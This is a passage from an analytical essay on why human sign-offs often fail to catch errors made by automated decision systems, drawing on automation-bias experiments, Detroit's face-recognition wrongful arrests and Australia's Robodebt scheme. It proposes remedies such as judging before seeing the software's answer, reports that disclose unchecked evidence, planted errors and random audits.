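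No participant in these experiments was in Ms Cole's position, reading a subordinate's report on a finding the subordinate was supposed to check. The results apply more directly to Mr Shah, who sees the software's figure of £1,000, knows where it came from, and can open the payslips. If he accepts the figure even though the payslips contradict it, he is showing automation bias in the ordinary sense.

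Ms Cole's mistake may have a different cause. She lacks the evidence if the report omits the payslips, and she may be deferring to a colleague if it presents the £1,000 as Mr Shah's own conclusion. A warning about trusting computers would not address that deference. Her view of AI would affect her decision only if she knew that software had produced the figure. The Greek experiment suggests that she might go wrong even with better information than she usually gets. The teachers who thought a colleague had proposed the harsh mark had every answer already labelled, but they still fell about 1.4 points short of correcting a three-point error.

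## How errors survive several layers of human review

Each of the Greek teachers worked alone. An agency might add a second reviewer to catch what the first one missed, but this works only if the second reviewer can see those errors. Suppose Mr Shah misses half the wrong findings he examines, and Ms Cole misses half of those he passes on. Only a quarter of the errors would then get through. But if Ms Cole reads only his report, she mostly can't see the errors he missed, because he could not write down a mistake he hadn't noticed.

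Opening the records doesn't help much either if both reviewers open the same ones. Suppose they each check the £1,000 against a payroll summary that gives Ms Reed's earnings as a single total. That total includes the duplicate wage, so the software, Mr Shah and Ms Cole would all arrive at the same wrong figure. Mr Shah or Ms Cole would have to look at the payslips to find the error.

### Uncertainty absorption

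March and Simon (1958), in *Organizations*, called part of this problem uncertainty absorption. Someone examines evidence and passes only their conclusion up the organisation, without the evidence or any doubts about it. Mr Shah, the caseworker, might notice that one month's earnings look high, phone the employer and get no answer. His report gives undeclared earnings of £2,000. Ms Cole approves it, and her monthly figures for the director include one confirmed overpayment of £1,000. The director now sees as confirmed a sum that Mr Shah half doubted, though nobody has lied.

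Large organisations have to rely on subordinates' reports to some extent, since a director can't read every payslip. The High Court of Australia accepted in *McQueen* that the same is true of ministers. But this reliance means that the people with the most authority over a decision often have less reason to doubt it than anyone else involved.

### What a second reviewer adds

An example with invented numbers shows how much this can matter. An agency's software produces 10,000 findings, of which 2,000 are wrong.

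| How the agency reviews findings | Errors left |
|---|---|
| Preparer catches half, no signer | 1,000 |
| Preparer catches half, signer reopens the files and catches half of the rest | 500 |
| Preparer catches half, signer sees only reports | 950 |
| Preparer relaxes and catches 40%, signer sees only reports | 1,140 |

In the third row, only a tenth of the 1,000 remaining errors are visible in the reports, for instance because a date contradicts the sum. The signer catches half of those 100. In the last row, the preparer checks less carefully because someone else will sign, which leaves 1,200 errors. The signer catches 60 of them, so the agency ends up with 1,140 errors, more than the 1,000 it would have had with no signer.

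The results come from one formula, in which the signer's catch rate is zero if there is no signer:

errors left = wrong findings × (1 − preparer's catch rate) × (1 − visible share × signer's catch rate)

The visible share is the proportion of the remaining errors that someone could detect from what the signer receives. It limits how many errors a signer can catch by reading carefully. A signer who caught every visible error would still miss 900 others. Adding signers who read the same reports does not change this limit. If each caught half of the visible errors that the previous one missed, five signers would leave about 903 errors.

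With these numbers, the preparer doesn't have to relax much to cancel the benefit of having a signer. A signer who sees only reports removes 5% of the errors that reach her, so if the preparer's catch rate falls from 50% to below about 47%, the agency ends up with more errors than if he had worked alone and kept catching 50%. A signer who reopens the files gives much better protection, leaving 1,000 errors even if the preparer catches nothing.

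The 500 in the second row is probably too low, because the errors that get past a preparer tend to be the hard ones. Suppose half of the 2,000 errors are easy to spot and half are hard, and anyone who opens the file catches 90% of the easy ones and 10% of the hard ones. The preparer still catches half overall, but 900 of the 1,000 errors he leaves are hard. The signer, who is as skilled and careful as he is, then catches 90 easy ones and 90 hard ones. That is only 18% of the errors that reach her, and 820 remain.

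### Two people watching one screen

The idea that the preparer relaxes is an assumption, but psychologists have observed similar behaviour. People tend to try less hard in a group than alone, which psychologists call social loafing. Skitka cites a 1989 experiment in which people had to spot brief flashes on a computer screen, and groups of three made more than twice as many errors as people working alone.

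*Automation bias and errors* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 2000) tested whether a second person protects against automation errors. Skitka's NASA report describes what appears to be the same experiment, which used the flight simulator from the earlier study, with 48 students flying alone and 96 flying in pairs. In each pair, the pilot steered and pressed all the buttons. The co-pilot had to help watch the gauges and map while working through 75 multiplication problems.

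The pairs did not do significantly better than the individuals. On average, crews of either size missed 1.85 of the six events that the automated aid failed to announce and followed 3.25 of its six wrong instructions. If each member of a pair had been fooled that often, independently of the other, and either could have stopped the mistake, the pair would have followed fewer than two wrong instructions on average. Neither telling students that they must verify every instruction nor displaying the word "Verify" beside each one had a significant effect.

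The co-pilots' arithmetic may explain some of this, and the experiment may have been too small to detect a modest benefit. The pairs also worked side by side, whereas Ms Cole starts after Mr Shah has finished. But the co-pilots had the evidence against the aid on the screen in front of them, an advantage Ms Cole lacks.

### The arrest of Robert Williams

In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in front of his wife and daughters for stealing watches from a shop, a theft he had nothing to do with. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) represented him. According to its *Williams v. City of Detroit*, his was the first publicly reported wrongful arrest based on a false face-recognition match. The ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2023) gives his account of what happened. Detroit later settled without admitting liability.

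A camera had filmed the theft in October 2018. The footage was badly lit, and the thief wore a hat and never looked directly at the camera. Detroit police sent a still image to the Michigan State Police, whose search returned a possible match with an expired driving licence photograph of Williams. The detective on the case, Donald Bussa, received Williams's name as an investigative lead.

Bussa put Williams's current licence photograph in a lineup with five others and arranged for a witness to look at them. The witness, a security consultant for the shop, had not been there on the day of the theft and had only watched the same footage. She knew that face recognition had produced the lead. She compared the photographs with a still from the video and picked Williams.

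Bussa then requested an arrest warrant. He mentioned the face-recognition "hit" but did not disclose that the witness had never seen the thief in person, or that the software had matched the expired photograph rather than the current one. He also left out that police had a licence plate number from other thefts he thought the same man had committed, and that nothing connected the plate to Williams. A magistrate issued the warrant, and Williams spent about 30 hours in jail.

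The magistrate would have seen two pieces of evidence against Williams, a match and an identification, but both came from one poor recording. The false match also made a false identification more likely. A face search selects people who look like the person in the image, so an innocent man it selects will often resemble that person more than the others in a lineup do. In a brief for a later case, the ACLU (2024) argued that an identification based solely on a face-recognition result is inherently suggestive.

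According to the complaint, James Craig, then the police chief, called Bussa's work "sloppy", which may be fair. Requiring a magistrate's approval is supposed to protect people from sloppy detective work, but it could not protect Williams from Bussa's omissions because Bussa decided what the magistrate read.

### Seven officials and the wrong woman

After that arrest, Detroit police adopted a face-recognition policy that included "three independent sign offs", the department told Michigan Public (*It didn't make sense at all*, 2024). When the department's software produced another false match in 2023, three people approved the lead.

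A man reported that a woman had spent several hours with him before an associate of hers took his car at gunpoint. Detective LaShauntia Oliver requested a face search using images from a petrol station camera. According to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Order Granting Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2025), the search produced 73 candidates, and an investigator narrowed them down to Porcha Woodruff. An analyst reviewed his choice, and a manager confirmed it. The victim then picked Woodruff's photograph from a lineup. Oliver requested a warrant, a captain and a prosecutor approved the request, and a magistrate signed the warrant.

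Officers arrested Woodruff on 16 February. Oliver said she realised they had the wrong person as soon as she saw Woodruff, because Woodruff was eight months pregnant and the woman in the footage was not. By then, seven officials, including Oliver, had approved or requested a step in the case. The lineup photograph was a mugshot from 2015.

The victim in Woodruff's case was a better witness than the consultant in Williams's because he had met the suspect, although he also told police he had passed out and might have been drugged. His memory did not come from the software, but he saw Woodruff's photograph only because the search had selected her, so his choice was a weaker check than it appeared. The EU AI Act's rule that two people must separately verify a biometric match would not necessarily solve this problem, since both might compare the same two misleadingly similar faces.

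The approvals also made the mistake harder to undo. Oliver said she could not disregard a valid warrant. She called the prosecutor's office but reached no one, and the magistrate told her only a prosecutor or judge could dismiss the warrant. Woodruff left custody that evening and went to hospital, where staff treated her for contractions. The charges remained until 7 March. Woodruff sued, and in August 2025 the court ruled without a trial for Oliver, by then the only defendant.

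Williams had settled with the city in June 2024. The city agreed to pay him $300,000, according to *Facial recognition technology incorrectly flagged a man as a shoplifting suspect* (White, 2024). It also agreed to follow new rules attached to the *Stipulated Order of Voluntary Dismissal with Prejudice* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, 2024). Under these rules, two examiners and a supervisor must sign each lead, and two commanding officers must approve in writing before police arrest the person or request a warrant.

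Other rules concern the evidence. Police need an independent basis for suspecting someone before they hold a photo lineup, and the witness must have seen the suspect in person. Police can't request a warrant based only on a face-recognition lead and a lineup. Any warrant request must include the report on the lead, which must disclose the original image, any features that make it less reliable, and the dates of other photographs of the same person in the database. Those dates might have prompted Williams's magistrate to ask why the software had matched an old photograph.

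In the formula, the signatures add reviewers and the disclosures increase the share of errors that reviewers can see. The rule against relying on a lead and a lineup would probably have prevented Woodruff's arrest, because Oliver decided to request the warrant after the victim's identification and a look at Woodruff's criminal history.

The reports must also carry a warning, in capital letters, that a match is not a positive identification. According to a letter from the ACLU of Maryland, police had received such warnings in most known cases of wrongful arrest and arrested the person anyway. Because a standard warning appears on every lead, it gives readers no particular reason to doubt any one of them.

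### What the Robodebt proposal left out

The officials in Detroit approved steps against one suspect at a time, whereas Australian ministers approved Robodebt, a method for calculating debts whose flaw affected hundreds of thousands of people. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) describes how Robodebt worked and reproduces many of the royal commission's findings.

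The software took a person's annual income from tax records, divided it by 26 and treated the result as their income in each fortnight. If this was more than they had declared while on benefits, the agency asked them to prove the figure wrong and demanded repayment if they didn't. Suppose someone earned A$13,000 in six months of work, then spent six months on benefits and correctly declared no earnings. The software would record earnings of A$500 for every fortnight, including the 13 on benefits, and would calculate A$6,500 of undeclared earnings that did not exist.

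The law required the agency to work out benefits from a person's income in each fortnight. Officials had averaged income for decades, but experienced staff first asked employers and the claimant for details, and averaged only when they could not get enough information. The new scheme left claimants to find that information themselves.

On 12 February 2015, the Department of Human Services, which ran benefit payments, sent a minute to Scott Morrison, then the social services minister and later prime minister. According to the royal commission, the department recognised in the minute that averaging was likely to misstate fortnightly income, was inconsistent with policy and needed a change in the law. On 20 February, Morrison authorised the department to develop the idea further.

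Less than five weeks later, the Cabinet committee that reviews spending approved the scheme, which was in one of 51 social services budget proposals. The proposal did not disclose the averaging or the legal obstacles to it. The royal commission found that averaging was still part of the plan, and that the Department of Social Services had advised that using it this way was unlawful. The commission concluded that the omissions were "apt to mislead Cabinet".

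Uncertainty absorption doesn't require dishonesty, but in this case the National Anti-Corruption Commission concluded that Mark Withnell, a senior official at Human Services, had intentionally misled the other department's officers while they were preparing the proposal. The royal commission had also criticised more senior people. It found that Morrison had failed in his responsibility to make sure Cabinet was properly informed, as The New Daily (2023) reported, although it accepted that his department should have told him about potential legal problems. Region quotes the royal commission's conclusion that Kathryn Campbell, who headed Human Services, knew the proposal was misleading and "chose to stay silent". The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that neither Morrison nor Campbell had engaged in corrupt conduct, which is a narrower question than whether they did their jobs properly.

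A minister who read only the proposal would not have learned about the averaging, whether someone had left it out dishonestly or by accident. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended that every new proposal state whether it needs legislation, and the government has since implemented this. Readers now expect that statement, so they can notice if it is missing.

Officials also misled an outside reviewer, the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government. The Ombudsman was independent of the departments but relied on them for evidence, and after examining the scheme in 2017 concluded that it was operating consistently with the law. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary at Social Services, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman. According to the royal commission, officials at first did not mention 2014 legal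 advice that averaging might be inconsistent with the legislation. They later supplied the advice along with a false explanation, and withheld the instructions that would have shown what the lawyers were advising on.

The government paused the scheme in January 2017, resumed it after the Ombudsman's report, and continued it until shortly after the Solicitor-General advised in September 2019 that aspects of the averaging were unlawful. According to Moynihan's *Robodebt*, nearly 381,000 people received compensation or had their debts reduced to zero.

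### Approving a case and approving a system

Ms Cole approves the recovery of £1,000 in a single case, Ms Reed's, whereas the Australian ministers approved a whole system. These approvals need different evidence. Checking whether the software counted Ms Reed's wage twice requires records such as her payslips, while finding out how often it makes that error requires a test on thousands of claims.

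Someone who reviews cases may also miss a fault in the system because the software is working as its designers intended. An official who checked a Robodebt calculation against the approved method would have found it correct, since A$13,000 divided by 26 is A$500. To find the fault, they would have had to question the method itself, as some staff did. Moynihan writes that compliance officers reported problems with the scheme verbally and in writing in early 2016, and that the agency's leaders dismissed their concerns.

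An agency can also use one kind of approval as an excuse for neglecting the other. While officials were developing Robodebt in 2014, a departmental lawyer worried about the accuracy of the debts and suggested that letters refer to a possible debt without giving an amount. Jason Ryman, a director working on the proposal, replied that this "would appear to defeat the purpose". A colleague later told the royal commission that the consensus in discussions with the lawyers was that internal reviews and appeals already dealt with the risk of inaccurate debts. The designers were therefore relying on reviewers to correct mistakes one case at a time, and only when a claimant challenged the debt. If those reviewers trusted the method because ministers had approved it, nobody would have checked it.

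Detroit's settlement set rules on evidence for each new arrest. To check the system as a whole, it also required the police to audit cases since 2017 in which an arrest or warrant followed a face-recognition lead, and to notify the prosecutor of any that lacked independent evidence.

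## How to make a sign-off a real check

Detroit's settlement added signatures, but it also changed what police must find out before anyone signs. Ms Reed's agency could do the same. Some remedies would help Mr Shah or Ms Cole find the duplicate wage, and others would let the agency measure how often its staff miss such errors.

### Deciding before the software's answer appears

Reviewers can make a provisional judgment before they see the software's, a remedy that researchers have tested more than most. Mr Shah would receive the declared earnings, payroll entries and payslips, and record what he thinks Ms Reed owes. The system would show him its figure of £1,000 only after that. If he had written £400, he would have to explain the discrepancy. He would still know that the software suspected an overpayment, because that is why the case reached him.

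*A Human in the Loop Is Not a Human in Charge*, from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), simulated welfare eligibility decisions with four language models in place of human reviewers. Across 16,070 decisions, showing the recommendation first reduced the correction of errors in routine cases by 16.7 to 43.1 percentage points. Its authors call the results directional and say they are not estimates of human behaviour.

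Designs meant to make people think about AI advice have some experimental support. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) analysed results from 199 people who looked at pictures of meals and tried to replace the ingredient with the most carbohydrate. A simulated AI system offered suggestions, a quarter of them based on the wrong ingredient. On those meals, people who saw the suggestion and an explanation straight away identified the right ingredient 8% of the time, compared with 27% for people who used one of three designs meant to make them think and 49% for people with no AI help. The designs therefore recovered less than half of the accuracy lost to the bad advice.

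Only one of the three designs made people decide before seeing the AI's suggestion. Another made them wait 30 seconds for it, and the third showed it only on request. The three did not differ significantly, so a pause might work as well as a provisional judgment. Across all the meals, people did better with AI help than without it, but they did no better with the three designs than with plain explanations. People gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance the most, so staff might resist them.

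A newer experiment, *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice* (Yan, 2026), found a clearer benefit from judging first. It randomly assigned 240 trainee teachers at a Chinese university to judge classroom scenarios before seeing an AI recommendation, to see the recommendation first, or to work without AI. They chose a teaching plan and a reason for it. When the recommendation was wrong, those who judged first chose the right plan and reason 53.5% of the time, compared with 37.3% for those who saw the recommendation first. When it was right, the two groups scored about the same (65.2% and 66.2%). Yan had not publicly registered the analysis plan in advance, and half the recommendations were wrong, which is hopefully a higher error rate than a benefit agency would ever face.

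Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) got a less encouraging result in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*. They asked 150 people in Spain to judge defendants' guilt from witness statements. In the case where the AI assessment was wrong, 66.2% of those who judged before seeing it were correct, compared with 36.8% of those who judged afterwards. But after both groups had seen the wrong assessment and chosen whether to confirm or modify it, 43.2% of the first group and 34.2% of the second were correct, and the difference was not significant.

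This may be partly because Yan's participants submitted their own final answer, whereas Agudo's had to confirm or modify the AI's. An agency could therefore make Mr Shah's £400 the starting point and ask him for a reason if he moves towards £1,000. It should also be careful about using software to rebut his figure. In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024), people decided first and then were shown why their choice was worse than the AI's. They relied on wrong advice about as much as people who got an ordinary one-sided explanation, and the researchers suspect that the rebuttal cancelled the benefit of deciding first.

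Ms Cole can't form her own judgment first if the report opens with the sum. The agency would have to send her the evidence before the recommendation, at least in a random share of cases. The main drawback is the time it takes, since she would have to redo the calculation to reach a provisional judgment. A hurried reviewer could also type in any figure just to make the software's answer appear.

### Reports that show their own gaps

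Mr Shah's report could contain four short entries on the overpayment:

- **Evidence:** payroll entries showing £2,000 that Ms Reed did not declare.
- **Source:** the software's match. Nobody has repeated the calculation.
- **Not checked:** the payslips that Ms Reed uploaded.
- **Best case against recovery:** she may already have declared some of these wages, and the payslips would show it.

Mr Shah could write all of this on a busy day even if he had not noticed the duplicate. Ms Cole would then know which documents to ask for, and that raises the visible share in the earlier error formula.

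The entries should point to evidence, not argue for the recommendation. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), an experiment on tutoring decisions, written reasoning from an AI system made people more likely to follow its wrong suggestions, while highlighting within the text had no significant effect. Prompts to reflect may not be enough. *Engaging with AI* (2025) reports that reflective questions led people to think more critically about an AI system's suggestions, but people still tended to follow the wrong ones.

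The entry for what nobody checked may be the hardest to fill in honestly. In one experiment in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), people declined to answer about 35% of the time without AI advice and 1% of the time with it. Once Mr Shah has a figure from the software, he may no longer feel that anything is uncertain. Before showing him the figure, the agency could have him list the documents he has opened.

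The form takes a few minutes per case and will fail if the entries become stock phrases, like the standard warning on face-recognition leads. The agency could return any report that was prepared without reading every document the claimant sent in.

### The file and Ms Reed's own words

Ms Cole can't see what a report leaves out, so the agency could attach to each report an automatic list of everything in the file, marking the items the report used. The payslips would be unmarked, so she could see that the report hadn't used them.

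The report should include in full anything short that Ms Reed has written, for the same reason that Nunez's letter should have reached the minister. The agency could also send Ms Reed the draft, with the payroll entries, before Ms Cole signs. She would probably spot the repeated month. This would delay each case by a week or two. It would also do little for people who don't open their post, so the agency shouldn't treat silence as agreement.

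Opening every file takes more time. At ten minutes each, 10,000 files would take about 1,670 hours, or roughly one full-time post. Giving Ms Cole access to the files takes less time, but she may not use it. The agency could log which documents she opens, but if she knows about the log, she may open them without reading them.

### Caseloads and the freedom to disagree

If Ms Cole signed all 10,000 cases herself over 220 working days, she would sign about 45 a day. At ten minutes each, that would take seven and a half hours. A limit of 30 a day would let her sign 6,600 a year, so the agency would need about half of another manager's time for the rest. Without it, people would wait longer for decisions, including people the software had wrongly flagged.

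Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, argues that time pressure and productivity targets turn scrutiny into routine acceptance. That is plausible, but it doesn't tell an agency where to set the limit. The agency could time some reviewers who do open the files and base an initial limit on the results. A limit gives Ms Cole time to check, but if her two-page reports still leave out the payslips, the extra time won't let her check them.

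Reviewers also have to be able to disagree safely. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) examines Avola, a tool that helps caseworkers in Amsterdam decide on benefits. A participant from a civil society organisation suggested that caseworkers might hesitate to depart from the tool's recommendations because they were short of time and would have to justify each departure to quality assurance staff. The study explored this as a possible failure but had not observed it. Still, tired staff have a reason to agree if they can do so with one click but must write a report to disagree.

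Suppressing reviewers' disagreement with an algorithm may only hide it. *A Framework of High-Stakes Algorithmic Decision-Making for the Public Sector* (2021), a study of child welfare work, found that caseworkers without autonomy gamed an algorithm to get the outcome they wanted.

An agency could ask reviewers for a one-line reason whether they accept or override the AI's advice, and inspect both kinds of decision equally often. It could also reward accuracy, since paying people for correct answers in the "I don't know" experiments made them more willing to override the AI's advice. A bonus for overriding would be a mistake because it would reward bad overrides as well as good ones. Staff also need protection from punishment for overriding, but their overrides should still be reviewed because some reflect prejudice, as the record of the Kentucky judges suggests.

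### Planting errors

To reward accuracy, the agency has to measure it, for example by planting errors. If managers correct 30 of 200 planted errors, they have caught 15%, and their true catch rate for errors of that kind is probably between 11% and 21%.

A planted error tests different things depending on where the agency puts it. If the agency alters the software's finding before Mr Shah sees it, the result reflects his work and Ms Cole's together. If it changes a sum in a finished report so that the sum contradicts the dates, it learns whether Ms Cole reads reports carefully. If the error can be found only by checking the payslips, the agency learns whether she opens the file.

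The agency should also include cases it has verified as correct, because a manager who changed every figure would catch every planted error. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) similarly counts "corrective" overrides of wrong advice separately from "detrimental" overrides of right advice.

Planted cases can also keep reviewers alert when real errors are rare. If the agency planted one case in every 50, Ms Cole would have an error to find about every eight hours, even if real errors turned up only about every 33 hours. Spatola recommends testing people after repeated use of a system, because earlier reliance on it can make them worse at noticing its mistakes.

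The agency has to pay somebody to build the test cases and must make sure they don't affect real people, preferably by inventing the claimants. Staff may also find planted errors easier to spot than real ones, or learn to recognise them, so a good score could overstate how well they catch real errors.

### A sampling plan for the overpayment cases

Reopening real cases avoids that problem. Suppose again the software produces 10,000 findings a year, and managers change 50 and approve 9,950. Each week for 50 weeks, a computer picks 12 of the approved findings at random. A reviewer who had no part in those cases works out each sum from the original records, including the payslips, before seeing the figure the manager signed. The reviewer also reopens all 50 changed cases.

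| Cases reopened | Found wrong | Estimate for the year |
|---|---|---|
| 600 of the 9,950 unchanged approvals | 27 (4.5%) | About 450 wrong approvals, with a likely range of 310 to 640 |
| All 50 changed findings | 10 | 40 errors corrected and 10 correct findings spoiled |

On these figures the software made about 490 errors, and managers corrected about 8% of them. Allowing for chance in the sample, the true share is probably between 6% and 11%. At half an hour a case, the exercise takes 325 hours, about a fifth of a full-time post.

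The agency should decide in advance what result would make it act. For example, if the low end of the range is above 2% of approvals, it might stop sending demands until it has found the cause. Here the low end is about 3%, so under that rule it would stop.

The errors may reveal their cause. If 15 of the 27 came from duplicate payroll entries, the year's approvals probably include about 250 such cases. The agency could then search all its findings for identical entries and correct Ms Reed's debt, even though her case was not in the sample.

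A yearly sample of 600 is too small for some purposes. If 500 of the approvals are for more than £5,000, the sample will include only about 30 of them. The agency could reopen another 100 of those, but should report them separately so that they don't distort the overall rate. Two yearly samples also wouldn't reliably show whether a new report form had cut the error rate from 4.5% to 3%, which would take about 2,500 cases in each year. Planted errors can give an earlier answer, since 200 before the change and 200 after it would very probably reveal a rise in the catch rate from 15% to 30%.

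The reviewer will also miss errors if they rely on the same payroll total as everyone else. The plan covers only the claims that the software flagged, so the agency would need a second sample from the unflagged claims to find people who were missed, such as those it was underpaying.

### Green's argument against oversight rules

An agency could run these tests and learn that its managers catch very few errors. Green (2022) thinks most governments haven't asked whether human oversight works. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, he surveyed 41 laws, guidance documents and other policies that call for people to oversee government algorithms, and concluded that the evidence doesn't support the assumption that people can do it.

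Green's second criticism is that the rules do harm, even unintentionally, by making flawed systems look safe. Austria's employment service praised its algorithm as objective and precise, but when people criticised it, the agency called it a mere "second opinion" that staff had to review. He argues that policymakers who don't trust an algorithm without frequent overrides should improve it or stop using it. The British promise that a member of staff will always decide is open to the same objection, since it doesn't indicate how often the software is wrong or whether staff notice.

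Green would require an agency to justify an algorithm in writing before using it in a high-stakes decision, and to show that people can oversee it and that it improves their decisions. The agency would test the oversight in experiments, first on members of the public, which is cheap, and then on the staff who would do the work, and it would plan to keep monitoring them. It would then publish its report and could not go ahead until a public review had approved it. Ms Reed's agency would have to run its planted-error test before launch, and if managers caught only 15% of the errors, it could hardly present their signatures as a safeguard.

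This would slow agencies down, and experiments may not predict how staff behave after three years of routine. Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, proposes a related incentive for the United States, in which courts would defer to agencies that had audited their AI tools against set standards. He argues the audits need not be expensive, because an agency can often reuse one evaluation across many decisions.

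One reply to Green is that overrides sometimes work. He acknowledges an evaluation of a child welfare screening tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which found that staff were able to override many of the tool's errors. He also accepts that treating people justly as individuals requires human judgment when a decision involves ethics or context. For example, Ms Cole can't learn from a test of the whole system that Ms Reed has just lost her job.

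Another reply is that removing human reviewers could be worse. Green agrees that the answer is "certainly not" to let algorithms run by themselves. Without Mr Shah and Ms Cole, nobody would correct even the errors they now catch.

Much of Green's evidence also comes from predictions, such as whether a defendant will reoffend. He points out that it is harder to judge an algorithm's prediction than to make one's own. But anyone who looks at the payslips can see a duplicate wage. Green's scepticism therefore seems less justified for checks against records, provided the reviewer has the records. His demand for proof still applies, since the agency can easily find out whether its staff look at them.

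### What a signature is worth if it catches few errors

Suppose managers spend three minutes on each of the 10,000 reports. They would spend 500 hours a year to correct 40 errors. If they instead used those hours to open 3,000 random files for ten minutes each, and caught half the errors in them, they would correct about 73. Signing everything is a poor way to find errors, although the law may require a signature on every case.

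A signature can still make Ms Cole answerable for the £1,000. Knowing this might make her more careful, though the experiments on accountability gave only weak support for that.

Ms Cole may also be able to show mercy. Even if Ms Reed did owe £1,000, Ms Cole could spread the repayments over two years or, if the law allowed, waive some of the debt. A catch rate doesn't measure this, because there is no error to catch. But she can't respond to hardship that the report leaves out, and she may be more generous to some claimants than to others. The agency could compare her decisions across groups of claimants, as it would compare error rates.

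Elish (2019) warns that when a technical system fails, blame tends to fall on the person operating it, even though more powerful institutions set the conditions. Green sees this pattern in Detroit. After the arrest of Robert Williams, representatives of the three companies behind the face-recognition system blamed the people who had used it. The police chief said that the investigation had failed, not the software, although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The detective and a commanding officer faced discipline.

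The warning fits the detective only in part, because he chose what to leave out of the warrant request. It fits Ms Cole much better if the agency sends her 45 reports a day without the payslips. Ms Reed could then complain about Ms Cole, who could not have known that the sum was wrong, while the people who chose the software and set the caseload remained unnamed.

The agency could instead hold each person responsible for what they control. Ms Cole would answer for how she used the evidence she had, including whether she asked for documents that the report listed as unchecked. A named senior official would sign and publish the yearly error estimate, along with the caseload limit and the report form. Unlike Ms Cole, that official could change the form, hire another manager or switch the software off.
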